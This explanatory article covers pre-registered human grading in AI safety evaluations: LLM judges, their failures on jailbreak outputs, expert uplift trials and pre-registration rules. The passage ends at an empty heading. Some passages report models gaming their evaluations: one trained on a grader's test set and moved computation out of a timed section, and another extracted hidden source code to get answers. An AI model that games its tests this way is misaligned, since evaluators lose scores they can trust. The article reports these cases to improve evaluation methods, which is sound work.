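# Pre-registered human grading in AI evaluation

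## What is pre-registered human grading?

Pre-registered human grading is a way of scoring an experiment in which researchers commit, before anyone can know the results, to having people judge the outcomes by rules already written down. Medical researchers have long done something similar in some drug trials, where a panel of doctors reads the case notes and decides which deaths count as heart attacks. Some researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous behaviour now do the same, because software often cannot determine whether an answer is harmful or a plan would work.

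A practical drawback of the method is that human graders are slow. Software can score thousands of answers in an afternoon, while experts may need weeks. During those weeks, the researchers have a complete set of software scores but not the human scores they promised to rely on.

### Trials, outputs and scores

An evaluation trial begins with a question about an AI system, for example whether a new model gives dangerous answers more often than the model it replaces. To answer it, researchers compare two or more conditions, called the *arms* of the trial. The arms may be two models, one model with and without a safety filter, or two groups of people, one with an AI assistant and one without. Evaluators call the last kind of trial a human uplift study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, cites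 a definition of these studies as measuring how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task, compared with existing tools such as internet search.

Each arm yields *outputs*, the individual pieces of work to be graded, such as answers, plans, transcripts or code changes. Every output receives a score, and the researchers add up the scores in each arm and compare the totals to reach their conclusion. If the scores are unreliable, the conclusion is too, even if the researchers chose the arms well.

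A *machine score* is a score that no person gave, and there are four common kinds.

Some AI evaluation scores come from tests or exact matching. A program runs a model's code to check whether it works, or compares the model's answer with a key. This kind of scoring is cheap and repeatable, but it can penalize an answer for its form. McCaslin and colleagues point out that an overly rigid key, such as one that rejects a correct answer in different units, can give a low score to a model with strong underlying abilities.

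A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into fixed categories, such as harmful and harmless. Its scores reflect the idea of harm used to label those examples, which may differ from the one used in the trial.

Laboratory instruments matter when the output is physical. If participants in an uplift study have to produce a protein, an instrument can measure how much of it their samples contain. The reading is hard to dispute, though it covers only the quantity the instrument detects.

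The newest kind comes from an *LLM judge*, a large language model that evaluators prompt to score outputs using a rubric, or written grading rules. In a sample passage that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to show good reporting, the judge compares each step of a laboratory protocol with a reference answer and awards one point per matching step. The evaluators run it five times on each question and keep the median score. In another of their sample passages, the developers also trained the judge on 2,847 expert-graded answers, so judges and classifiers can overlap. A judge is distinguished by its use of a rubric, which evaluators can rewrite without retraining the model.

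A *human grade* is a score from a person who applies the rubric to the output. McCaslin and colleagues consider expert grading slow and expensive, but often the most credible method for complicated tasks. Under their standard, a report that uses human graders should give their number and qualifications, the grading process, and how far they agreed. A report that uses a model grader should identify the model, describe its instructions, and state whether anyone checked its scores against human graders or another automated grader. By convention, evaluators treat human grades as the authority, normally using them to check model grades and seldom the reverse. Human graders are still fallible, because they tire, read rubrics differently and have their own biases.

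### An invented trial

Suppose a trial has two arms, A and B, such as an older and a newer version of one model. Each arm contains 1,000 free-text outputs, and the question for each output is whether it is harmful. An LLM judge scores all 2,000 on the first day. The researchers have also promised that experts will grade them, which will take weeks.

In one example passage by McCaslin and colleagues, graders spend eight minutes on each question. At that pace, one person would need about 267 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks, to read 2,000 outputs once. A careful plan usually requires several people to read every output, which multiplies the total hours by the number of readers.

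Suppose that if the experts graded everything, they would find 20% of the outputs harmful in both arms, 200 in A and 200 in B. The true difference between the arms, meaning the difference people would find under the registered rules, is therefore zero. Any gap in the judge's scores must come from the judge's errors, which may be more common in one arm than in the other. On the first day, the researchers don't know that the true difference is zero. They have the judge's scores, a promise of human grading, and perhaps a release date.

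### What the researchers promise

*Pre-registration* means making a time-stamped record of the plan, in public or in escrow, before the results can be known. In the invented trial, the researchers might post their rubric and analysis plan to a public registry a week before either model produces an output. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) describes the core of pre-registration as committing to analytic steps without knowing the outcomes in advance. The *grading plan* is the part of the record that specifies the graders, the rubric, the outputs they will read, how they will settle disagreements, and the deadline.

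Researchers pre-register partly because people who have seen a result tend to believe they expected it. Nosek and colleagues argue that good intentions do not prevent this. They give the example of a researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, and afterwards decides that the one that improved was the relevant one. Choosing this way also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A researcher who can choose among the five afterwards has more than quadrupled the risk, perhaps without noticing.

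The *primary endpoint* is the one measure that the researchers name in advance to decide the trial's main question. In the invented trial, it is the difference between A and B in the share of outputs that human graders find harmful. The judge's scores may be informative, and the researchers may report them, but those scores do not decide the main question.

*Blinding* means keeping from graders any information that could sway them, such as the arm, the name of the model or the machine score. In the invented trial, the experts would read the 2,000 outputs in shuffled order, with nothing to show which version wrote each one. In the plan for a real British trial of a course for people with epilepsy, *Self-management education for adults with poorly controlled epilepsy (SMILE (UK))*, researchers ask participants not to reveal which group they are in. If a participant reveals it at the six-month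 visit, a different researcher does the next assessment.

*Unblinding* is the moment when analysts learn which outputs belong to which arm. In the invented trial, a colleague would hold the key and hand it over after the last human grade is in. The order matters because an analyst who already knows the arms can bias the comparison through many small choices, such as which unclear outputs to drop.

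*Adjudication* is the registered procedure that turns differing human grades into one. For instance, if two experts disagree about an output in the invented trial, a third might read it without seeing their grades and cast the deciding vote. Studies nearly always need such a procedure. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, had two people independently score each of 106 registered study plans against a detailed protocol. The two gave the same score in about 75% of cases and discussed the rest until they agreed. A known risk of discussion is that the more senior or more stubborn grader may prevail.

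### Where the practice came from

Registration began in medicine because trials with disappointing results often went unpublished, which made treatments look better than they were. The proposal to fix this by registering trials in advance dates to 1986, according to the review *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence*. The United States made registration a legal requirement for some trials in 1997, and the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public on 29 February 2000, according to an official timeline, *History, Policies, and Laws*. NLM's *Debut of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2000) reported that the registry held over 4,000 studies. Its stated purpose was to help patients and doctors find information about trials.

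Registration gained force in September 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it at or before the enrolment of the first patient. The rule, set out in ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration*, covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, with a short grace period for trials already under way. Researchers had to state their hypothesis and define their primary and secondary outcome measures. By May 2005, before the rule took effect, the editors were complaining about meaningless entries. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) noted in *Update on Trials Registration* that some drug companies had typed "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. A registration does little good if researchers can reinterpret it later. The editors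 adopted a list of 20 required fields, in which the primary outcome had to include its time of measurement, as in "blood pressure at 12 months".

The social sciences followed. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Preregistration in the Social Sciences* (2013) lists a registry that the poverty research centre J-PAL had run since 2009. It also describes a service from EGAP, a network of political scientists, which would keep a sensitive plan private and publish it on an agreed trigger. Such a service suits AI evaluators whose rubrics might contain dangerous detail. The American Economic Association decided in April 2012 to set up its own registry, according to its *About the registry*. J-PAL's *Celebrating a decade of the AEA RCT Registry* reports that the registry held more than 7,400 registrations by its tenth birthday. In psychology and neighbouring fields, many researchers used the Open Science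 Framework, a free online platform. Bakker and colleagues count 38 pre-registrations there in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019.

Bakker and colleagues observe that pre-registration resembles the registration of clinical trials, with an added focus on the planned analyses. Two of the loopholes they looked for in study plans directly concern grading. Researchers could code or discard data without blinding, or they could try different ways to score the main outcome. A grading plan is meant to close both loopholes. Some AI researchers have proposed that evaluators pre-register as well.

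Pre-registration has spread widely, but it is less clear how much good it has done. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found that 17 of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit. Nosek and colleagues cite the same study for a dramatic fall in positive results once researchers had to register their primary outcomes. They rightly class this as correlational evidence, because other things about heart trials may have changed over the same years. When they wrote, they did not think there was enough experimental evidence that pre-registration makes findings easier to reproduce. Researchers also do not always follow their registered plans. In one sample of pre-registered studies that Nosek and colleagues discuss, 70% of the published papers left out at least one outcome variable. Readers could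 discover these omissions only by comparing the papers with the registered plans.

### Two meanings of "open"

From here on, *open grading* means human grading that the plan requires and that the graders have not finished. The term is unrelated to "open-label" in medicine, which describes a trial where patients and doctors know who is receiving which treatment. Grading can be both open and blinded. In the second week of the invented trial, for example, the experts do not know which version wrote which output, and they still have hundreds of outputs to grade.

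Unfinished human grading is awkward because the judge's 2,000 scores already look like a result. Whether the researchers needed human graders depends on the kind of output and on how much harm a wrong score would do. If they did, the value of the human grades depends on how the researchers run the grading. While the experts are still reading, someone will want to know what the judge's scores show about the difference between A and B.

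## Which safety evaluations need human graders, and which do not?

Evaluators need human graders when the score depends on a judgement that nobody has turned into a reliable check. This is likely when the outputs are free text, or long records of what an AI agent did, with no answer key. It is also likely when the outputs look unlike those on which someone last checked the machine scorer, when the LLM judge is related to one of the models in the trial, or when a wrong conclusion would be so serious that a fairly good scorer is not good enough. The invented trial has free-text outputs and no answer key, and if the developer of A and B also made the judge, the judge would be related to both models.

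### Where a machine score is enough

Many safety tests have an answer key, and for these a human grader adds little except cost. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model scored 0.574 on a multiple-choice virology test, against an average of 0.221 for experts. A person checking the model's answers against the key would get the same score.

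A test without multiple-choice options can still have a measurable answer. For the same card, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics gave the model unpublished RNA sequences and asked it to predict a property that experiments had already measured. One score is the correlation between predictions and measurements, which expert graders could not improve on. Some laboratory trials come close to this. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, scientists who did not know each participant's group checked the biological outputs against criteria fixed in advance. Even an uplift study can use a plain accuracy measure if its tasks allow one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate on benchmark tasks than novices without access (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).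 A modest amount of scoring error would not erase an effect that large.

A machine score can also be enough when only one of its possible results has to be reliable. Anthropic used to give its models a suite of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up AI research dramatically. Whether a pass was informative didn't matter much. This worked until models stopped failing, and Mythos Preview now does so well that, according to Anthropic, its results are no longer evidence that it lacks those skills.

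Tests with answer keys tend to become too easy for AI systems. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes how, within a few years, AI systems reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge, well above those of human experts. Evaluators then have to move to longer, more open tasks, which lack answer keys.

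### Outputs without an answer key

Code seems easy to score by machine because a program can run the tests. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measines what AI systems can do, published a study of how well tests substitute for human review. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written to fix real issues in those projects. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores changes by running tests. By METR's per-model counts, 265 of the changes had passed the tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to see whether the tests reject good work. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

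To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the most any author could expect and divided the AI models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets a corrected score of 50%. The correction narrowed the gap between the automated score and the maintainers' approval rate from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2 (standard error 2.7). Roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue.

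The correction is imprecise because it rests on only 47 changes. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could become anything from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. METR also concedes that reviewers may have recognized some of the human changes, which would inflate the 68% and make the AI models look worse than they are. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed an automated grader, which may have made them lenient. The AI models had one attempt each and, unlike a human developer, no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not claim to have found a limit on what they can do. The newest model tested dates from late 2025. I would still expect a gap with newer models, but not necessarily one of the same size.

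METR measured whether code is useful, not whether it is harmful, but limited coverage is also a problem for safety evaluations. A test checks only what its writer thought of, while a maintainer can notice that a change fixes one thing and breaks another. An automatic safety scorer that uses a checklist is limited in the same way as a test. A plan for a dangerous project could contain every item on the list and still fail at a step that only a specialist would question, and a code change could pass every test and still contain a security hole.

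The 24-point gap found for software tests does not carry over to safety evaluations, and neither does the direction of the error. The tests were too generous, but a harm classifier could just as easily be too strict. The consequences differ too. Someone who trusts the tests will overrate a coding tool and waste some time. In a trial of dangerous capabilities, an over-generous scorer raises a false alarm, but an over-strict one can miss a plan that would work, which is worse. METR's 31 failed changes are mildly reassuring about whether tests are too strict, since the maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of the 27 issues involved.

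Agents pose a further problem because they can sometimes exploit the scoring. In one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, Mythos Preview moved the computation out of the timed part of the program. In another, it found the grader's test set and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such runs and had people check every run that reached the maximum score. Having people check results that look too good is a sensible compromise where the machine score is mostly sound.

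### Outputs the scorer has not met

Developers usually validate safety judges by measuring how well the judges agree with people on a fixed set of outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint from the Technical University of Munich and Mila in Montreal, tests what happens to that agreement when the outputs change.

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and gave them to four open-weight models, both without an attack and under four published attacks. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs. Of the 6,642 it flagged, the researchers labelled 2,370 and paid a commercial service to label the other 4,272. The hired labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers later reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with them on harmful or harmless in 95% of cases. Labels ran from 1 (outright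 refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. Labellers judged whether the model was complying with the request, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

StrongREJECT flagged all 6,642 outputs in this set as harmful. People found 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%, so more than three-quarters of the flags were false positives. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.)

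The researchers then ran four other safety judges on the labelled outputs and looked for three kinds of shift. An attack can distort an output's wording so that it no longer resembles the harmful text a judge has learned to detect. Models also differ in style, so a judge that works on one model's outputs may be less accurate on another's. The third kind, which the researchers call data shift, comes from the subject matter, since subtle propaganda may be harder to recognize than explicit violence.

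For the main comparison, they balanced the data so that half the outputs were harmful for every pairing of model and attack. This left 2,746 outputs, on which guessing would score 50%. Many of the judges scored close to that. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's own classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and 58% of the time for Google's larger Gemma-27B. Both figures are poor, but the 13-point gap is a bigger problem for anyone comparing two models, because the classifier's errors would affect them unevenly.

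Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless did not make the judges accurate. On the Llama outputs, one judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%. Adding more judges did not help much, since they tend to make the same mistakes. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on outputs that the other three had all got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, its accuracy on those outputs would have stayed near 54%.

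The title overstates the result a little. StrongREJECT had already removed the outputs it classified as safe, including most of the easy cases such as flat refusals, so a judge would look much better on the full set. The study also does not measure how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the ones it removed. The four judges date from 2024, and a current frontier model with a careful rubric might do better. The result is still serious because the flagged outputs determine the reported success rate. In one comparison, the attack that ranked first on uncorrected scores ranked last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

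The researchers propose three remedies. The first is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of its alarms that people confirm. The second is to collect several flagged outputs for each request before concluding that a model has complied, because a single alarm may be false. The third is to use only requests that judges handle consistently. Keeping the 41 most consistently judged requests raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline that the paper reports as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The researchers published these requests as a benchmark called ReliableBench, along with 971 hard cases for testing future judges.

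The precision correction is useful, but it needs human labels and corrects only for false positives. Suppose the judge in the invented trial flags 300 of arm A's 1,000 outputs, and experts confirm 160 of them. The corrected rate is 16%, much closer to the true 20% than the judge's 30%, but it misses the 40 harmful outputs among the 700 that the judge passed and no expert reviewed. For ReliableBench, an accuracy of 70% is still low, and dropping the requests that judges find hard may also drop the subtle harms that an evaluator most wants to catch.

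An LLM judge may also favour the style of a model that shares its developer or training data, or have the same blind spots. Self-preference is a known bias of LLM judges. Choosing an unrelated judge is an easy precaution, but the shared mistakes among the four safety judges suggest that it doesn't fully prevent these problems.

### The case for the automatic grader

The best argument against human grading is that the people evaluators can afford to hire may be no better at it than a language model. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of getting a language model to grade open-ended work. It used four collections that experts had already graded: school essays, long answers about biology, records of AI agents carrying out a DNA-ordering task, and outputs from HarmBench. It measured error as the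 average distance between the automatic and expert grades, as a fraction of the grading scale.

The simplest method, which puts the instructions, rubric and scale into a single prompt and asks for a grade, did best overall. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader, the error on HarmBench was 0.098, or about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. An older open model built specially for grading had an error of 0.346.

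Dev and colleagues also tried human graders without expertise. Three administrative assistants graded essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the biology answers. The single-prompt grader came closer to the experts than the assistants, by 3 percentage points on the essays and 1.5 on the biology, though only the essay result was statistically significant. It also took less than a thousandth as much time and money. Even at a crowd-work website's pay rates, the assistants would have cost more than 400 times as much as the single-prompt grader.

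The case for automatic graders is strong, especially in a trial as large as the invented one, because they can score everything again if someone finds a fault in the rubric. They also reduce the number of people who have to read dangerous material. A well-tested prompt is probably a better choice than three assistants with no relevant training, and Dev and colleagues recommend using automatic graders to replace or support non-experts.

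The study could not compare the machine's accuracy with an expert's, because it used the expert grades as the standard. Suppose a second panel of biologists had graded the 48 biology answers, on which GPT-4.1's error was 0.120. If the new panel had also differed from the first by about 0.12, GPT-4.1 would be as good as another set of experts, and paying people to grade would be hard to justify. If the new panel had differed by only 0.03, GPT-4.1's error would be four times as large as the experts'. The existing data could give a partial answer. Three biologists graded each answer and the study averaged their grades, so someone could compare each biologist with the average of the other two. This isn't possible for the agent records, because only one expert graded each.

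No non-expert graded the HarmBench outputs, so the finding that automatic graders match or beat non-experts rests on essays and biology answers. GPT-4.1's accuracy also depended on its prompt. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the HarmBench rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.436 on the same outputs. An evaluator who relies on the main result but writes a new prompt therefore can't tell which of those errors to expect. Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to check their automatic graders against domain experts before using them.

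HarmBench appears in both this report and the Coin Flip study, with very different results, probably in part because the outputs differed. Dev and colleagues used the benchmark's own collection of graded outputs, while the Munich and Montreal researchers generated new ones and kept only those that had already been flagged. The graders and the error measures also differed, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from the outputs. An evaluator with new models and new prompts is closer to the second situation, and should get some human grades before trusting Dev and colleagues' result.

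### When a mistake is expensive

A scorer that is wrong one time in ten may be good enough for tracking a monthly trend, but it may not be good enough for deciding whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want studies to be pre-registered, with national AI safety institutes keeping sensitive plans in a secure repository. Four of the nine entries in their review of public studies give no sample size, which suggests that current practice is far from this standard.

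The only study in that review with public data, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), is also an early example of how to do expert grading. In it, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on five research tasks, half of each group with only the internet and half with GPT-4 as well. An outside specialist in biological risk used a detailed rubric to score the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without seeing whether a participant had used GPT-4. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with an automatic grader.

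Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only measure, so the result depended on the choice of primary endpoint. Expert grading also left the completeness scores hard to interpret, because answers written with the model tended to be longer and OpenAI could not tell whether they were more complete or whether participants had just written more down. OpenAI reports that the second expert confirmed the grades but gives no separate scores from that expert, so readers cannot tell how far the two would have agreed on their own.

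Anthropic says that biodefense experts graded the plans in its earlier trials against a detailed rubric. Its later trials also used expert graders. Future of Life Institute (2025) compares seven AI developers and names the consulting firm Deloitte as the grader in one of Anthropic's trials. It lists no human uplift trial for the other six developers, including OpenAI and Meta, although Vaccaro and colleagues include earlier studies by both.

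Anthropic's 2026 cards are less uniform in how they describe grading. In one trial for Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for a difficult virology procedure, which were graded on a 96-point rubric with 18 points at which an error would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used the model made 4.3 of these critical errors on average, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic would have considered notable. Anthropic does not state in the card who applied the rubric, or whether they knew which group had written each protocol. In a second trial, ten participants wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario, and Anthropic reports that several outside experts graded the plans independently. The experts found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

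In the same card's automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80. A reader who saw only these results would have been more alarmed than one who had also read the expert grades. The difference does not prove the automated scores wrong, because people did not grade those outputs and the tasks differ from the trials.

By September, Anthropic openly doubted one of its automatic scorers. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it warns that the scoring on a DNA design test may exclude valid approaches and pass some solutions that would not work in a living system. Anthropic plans to drop the test, and it calls its automated evaluations "necessary but not sufficient" for judging chemical and biological risk. It also relies on people. In one exercise, the same graders rated all five teams and could not reliably tell the work of specialists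 from that of generalists. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations. More participants would help, but each one produces more work to grade, and readers cannot weigh the result if the card omits who graded it.

### Choosing a grader

The evidence supports these working rules. Where two of them conflict, the one that asks for more human grading should win.

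- If an answer key or a physical measurement settles the question, use the machine score, and have a person read a few rejected outputs in case the key is too rigid.
- If a machine-scored test only has to rule a danger out, use it for as long as models still fail it.
- If the outputs are free text or agent records, make human grades the primary endpoint, unless someone has checked this scorer, with this exact prompt, against experts on outputs from the models in the trial.
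- If the judge shares a developer or model family with either arm, replace it, and still have people grade a sample.
- If the only available graders are non-experts, test an automatic grader against a small set of expert grades before hiring them.
- If the result will help decide whether to release a system that could do serious harm, pay for experts and register that promise before the first output exists.

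## What must be fixed before anyone reads the outputs?

A promise of expert grading is worth little if the researchers can still change the grading rules once they have an idea of the result, which can happen very early in an AI evaluation. In the invented trial, anyone writing the experts' rubric in the second week may already know that the judge rated B as more harmful than A. An honest researcher who trusts the judge will think wording that leads to the same result is better.

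Experiments on AI agents are cheap to rerun and leave researchers a great many choices, so a researcher can try dozens of versions and report one. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, contrasts them with two other kinds of research. Experiments on people also leave many choices, but each new attempt takes time and money. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave few choices. Human grading makes AI experiments somewhat slower and more expensive to repeat, because people have to read the outputs again. But once the grades are in, researchers can change the cut-off or the way of settling disagreements for free, and swap the judge for very little money.

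### How small choices add up

Researchers in the invented trial could bend at least five choices after seeing results:

- the wording of the rubric, for example whether a safety warning makes dangerous instructions less harmful
- the cut-off, for example whether a 3 on a five-point scale counts as harmful
- which outputs count, for example whether to include refusals and unfinished answers
- whose view prevails when graders disagree
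- which judge to use, and with what prompt

A single choice, such as whether to count refusals, can create a finding. Suppose model A refuses 300 of its 1,000 requests, model B refuses 100 of its 1,000, and the expert graders find 200 harmful outputs from each. If every output counts, both rates are 20%. If the researchers drop refusals as "non-responses", the rates become 200 in 700 (28.6%) for A and 200 in 900 (22.2%) for B. That gap would be significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.004), and A would look more dangerous because it refuses more often. Harm per answered request is a reasonable measure, but researchers who choose it after seeing both sets of rates are also choosing the result.

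Smaller choices can add up to the same effect. With 1,000 outputs in each arm and a harm rate near 20%, a gap of about 3.5 percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the example below, each change widens the gap by only 1.3 points.

| Rules in force | Harmful in A | Harmful in B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered rules | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Also ignore safety warnings | 205 | 218 | 0.48 |
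| Also let the stricter grader prevail | 211 | 237 | 0.16 |
| Also count unfinished answers that were heading towards harm | 213 | 252 | 0.04 |

Someone could defend every row, but a researcher who can see the counts will tend to keep the changes that widen the gap and forget the ones that narrow it.

Each choice left open multiplies the number of possible analyses. Two wordings, three cut-offs, two rules on refusals and three ways of settling disagreements give 36 ways to turn the same outputs into a result, before counting the choice of judge. Choosing among five unrelated measures raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 23%, and choosing among 36 would raise it to 84%. The real figure for these 36 is lower because they all use the same outputs, but it would still be 40% if they behaved like ten unrelated tests. Fixing any one of the 36 in advance keeps the risk at 5%, provided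 that the arms really are equal under that rule.

Vaccaro shows how widely results can vary in tests of anchoring, a human bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. She tested nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 combinations. On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from below zero to above 1.0. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, depending on the combinations chosen. The demonstration shows how much room researchers have to mislead themselves. It doesn't measure how often they do, because some of the spread must reflect real differences between models and questions.

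Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied the same problem in language models used as scorers, which is closer to the invented trial. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 social-science studies with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, and collected 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and checked whether the conclusions were correct.

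Even with the best models, the labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. For small models, it was about half. Most of these errors were missed effects. Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and at least one hid the effect for 98.1% of the hypotheses with a real one.

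Baumann and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that their analysis accounted for. This is compatible with the 94.4%, because changing the prompt barely affects how often a model misleads researchers on average, but someone searching for a false result needs only one combination that gives it. Errors were most common, approaching 70%, when the p-value was close to 0.05, as it is likely to be when the gap between two arms is small. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology, and judging harm may not be one of the low-risk tasks. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model and prompt, and report every combination they tried.

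### A rule for runs that cheat

One unsettled scoring rule can matter more than all of these. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

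METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Because METR already had a rule for scoring cheating, it did not have to choose among three figures after seeing them. It still considers none of the three robust, and it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR also had to find the cheating before it could apply the rule. A grading plan therefore needs to define cheating, name a person to look for it, and set a rule for scoring it.

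### When to register the plan

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register the plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase, before collecting the main data. At the end of the sixth, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

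The order makes sense, but it leaves a gap for human grading. Evaluators write the rubric and recruit and train graders in the fourth phase, after registration, so they could follow the protocol faithfully and register a plan with no rubric in it. In the fifth phase, they define rules for excluding data after a first look at the data. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to document such changes, which helps, but a reader still cannot tell whether an exclusion rule that looks sensible would have seemed so to someone who had not seen the results.

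Vaccaro's proposed template could close the gap by letting researchers register in stages. They state in advance what they will do if a pilot goes badly. In her example, they will lengthen the context by 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%. The team in the invented trial could register its design first, test the rubric on practice outputs, and file the final rubric with a new time stamp before A or B produces anything.

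### The graders

The plan should state the number of graders, which depends partly on time. At eight minutes an output, three readings of all 2,000 outputs take 800 hours. Five graders each reading 20 hours a week would need eight weeks. Two readings instead of three would save a third of the hours but leave nobody to break a tie.

Graders' qualifications should be specific enough to check, such as "a doctorate in microbiology" instead of "experts". McCaslin and colleagues warn that recruitment can introduce bias. For instance, graders found through a consultancy that the developer often employs may share the developer's view of what counts as dangerous.

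Graders should work without seeing each other's scores and have no stake in the result. The plan should also record who can change or block the findings. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions. But it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. Graders who work under a similar agreement should disclose it.

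Graders should practice on outputs from outside the trial, perhaps from an older model, because they will argue over these outputs and the rubric will change. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample passages, each grader attends a two-hour session on the rubric with practice examples. In another, the research team refines the rubric while reviewing test responses from an automatic grader. If those responses came from the trial itself, the team would be changing the rubric after seeing results. The plan should also set a pass mark for the practice outputs and state what happens to a grader who fails.

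### The rubric, the cut-off and the margin

Researchers should register the rubric word for word, along with the cut-off that turns a grade into "harmful" or "harmless". They should also register the details of the LLM judge, even if its scores are only secondary. Vaccaro's template includes the judge's exact version, its full prompt, and what to do if the judge refuses or several judges disagree. Providers can change a model without changing its name, so she also encourages researchers to record the date of access and archive the complete logs.

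Researchers who hope to show that A and B are equally safe also need to set an *equivalence margin*, the largest gap they are willing to treat as negligible, before anyone reads the outputs. Failing to find a significant gap isn't enough, because a small or noisy trial would often miss a real one. If the experts find 200 harmful outputs in each arm, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3.5 to +3.5 points. The team can then conclude that the versions are practically equivalent if its margin is five points, but not if it is two. If the team picked the margin after seeing the interval, it could choose one that gave the conclusion it wanted.

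### The sample and the number of grades

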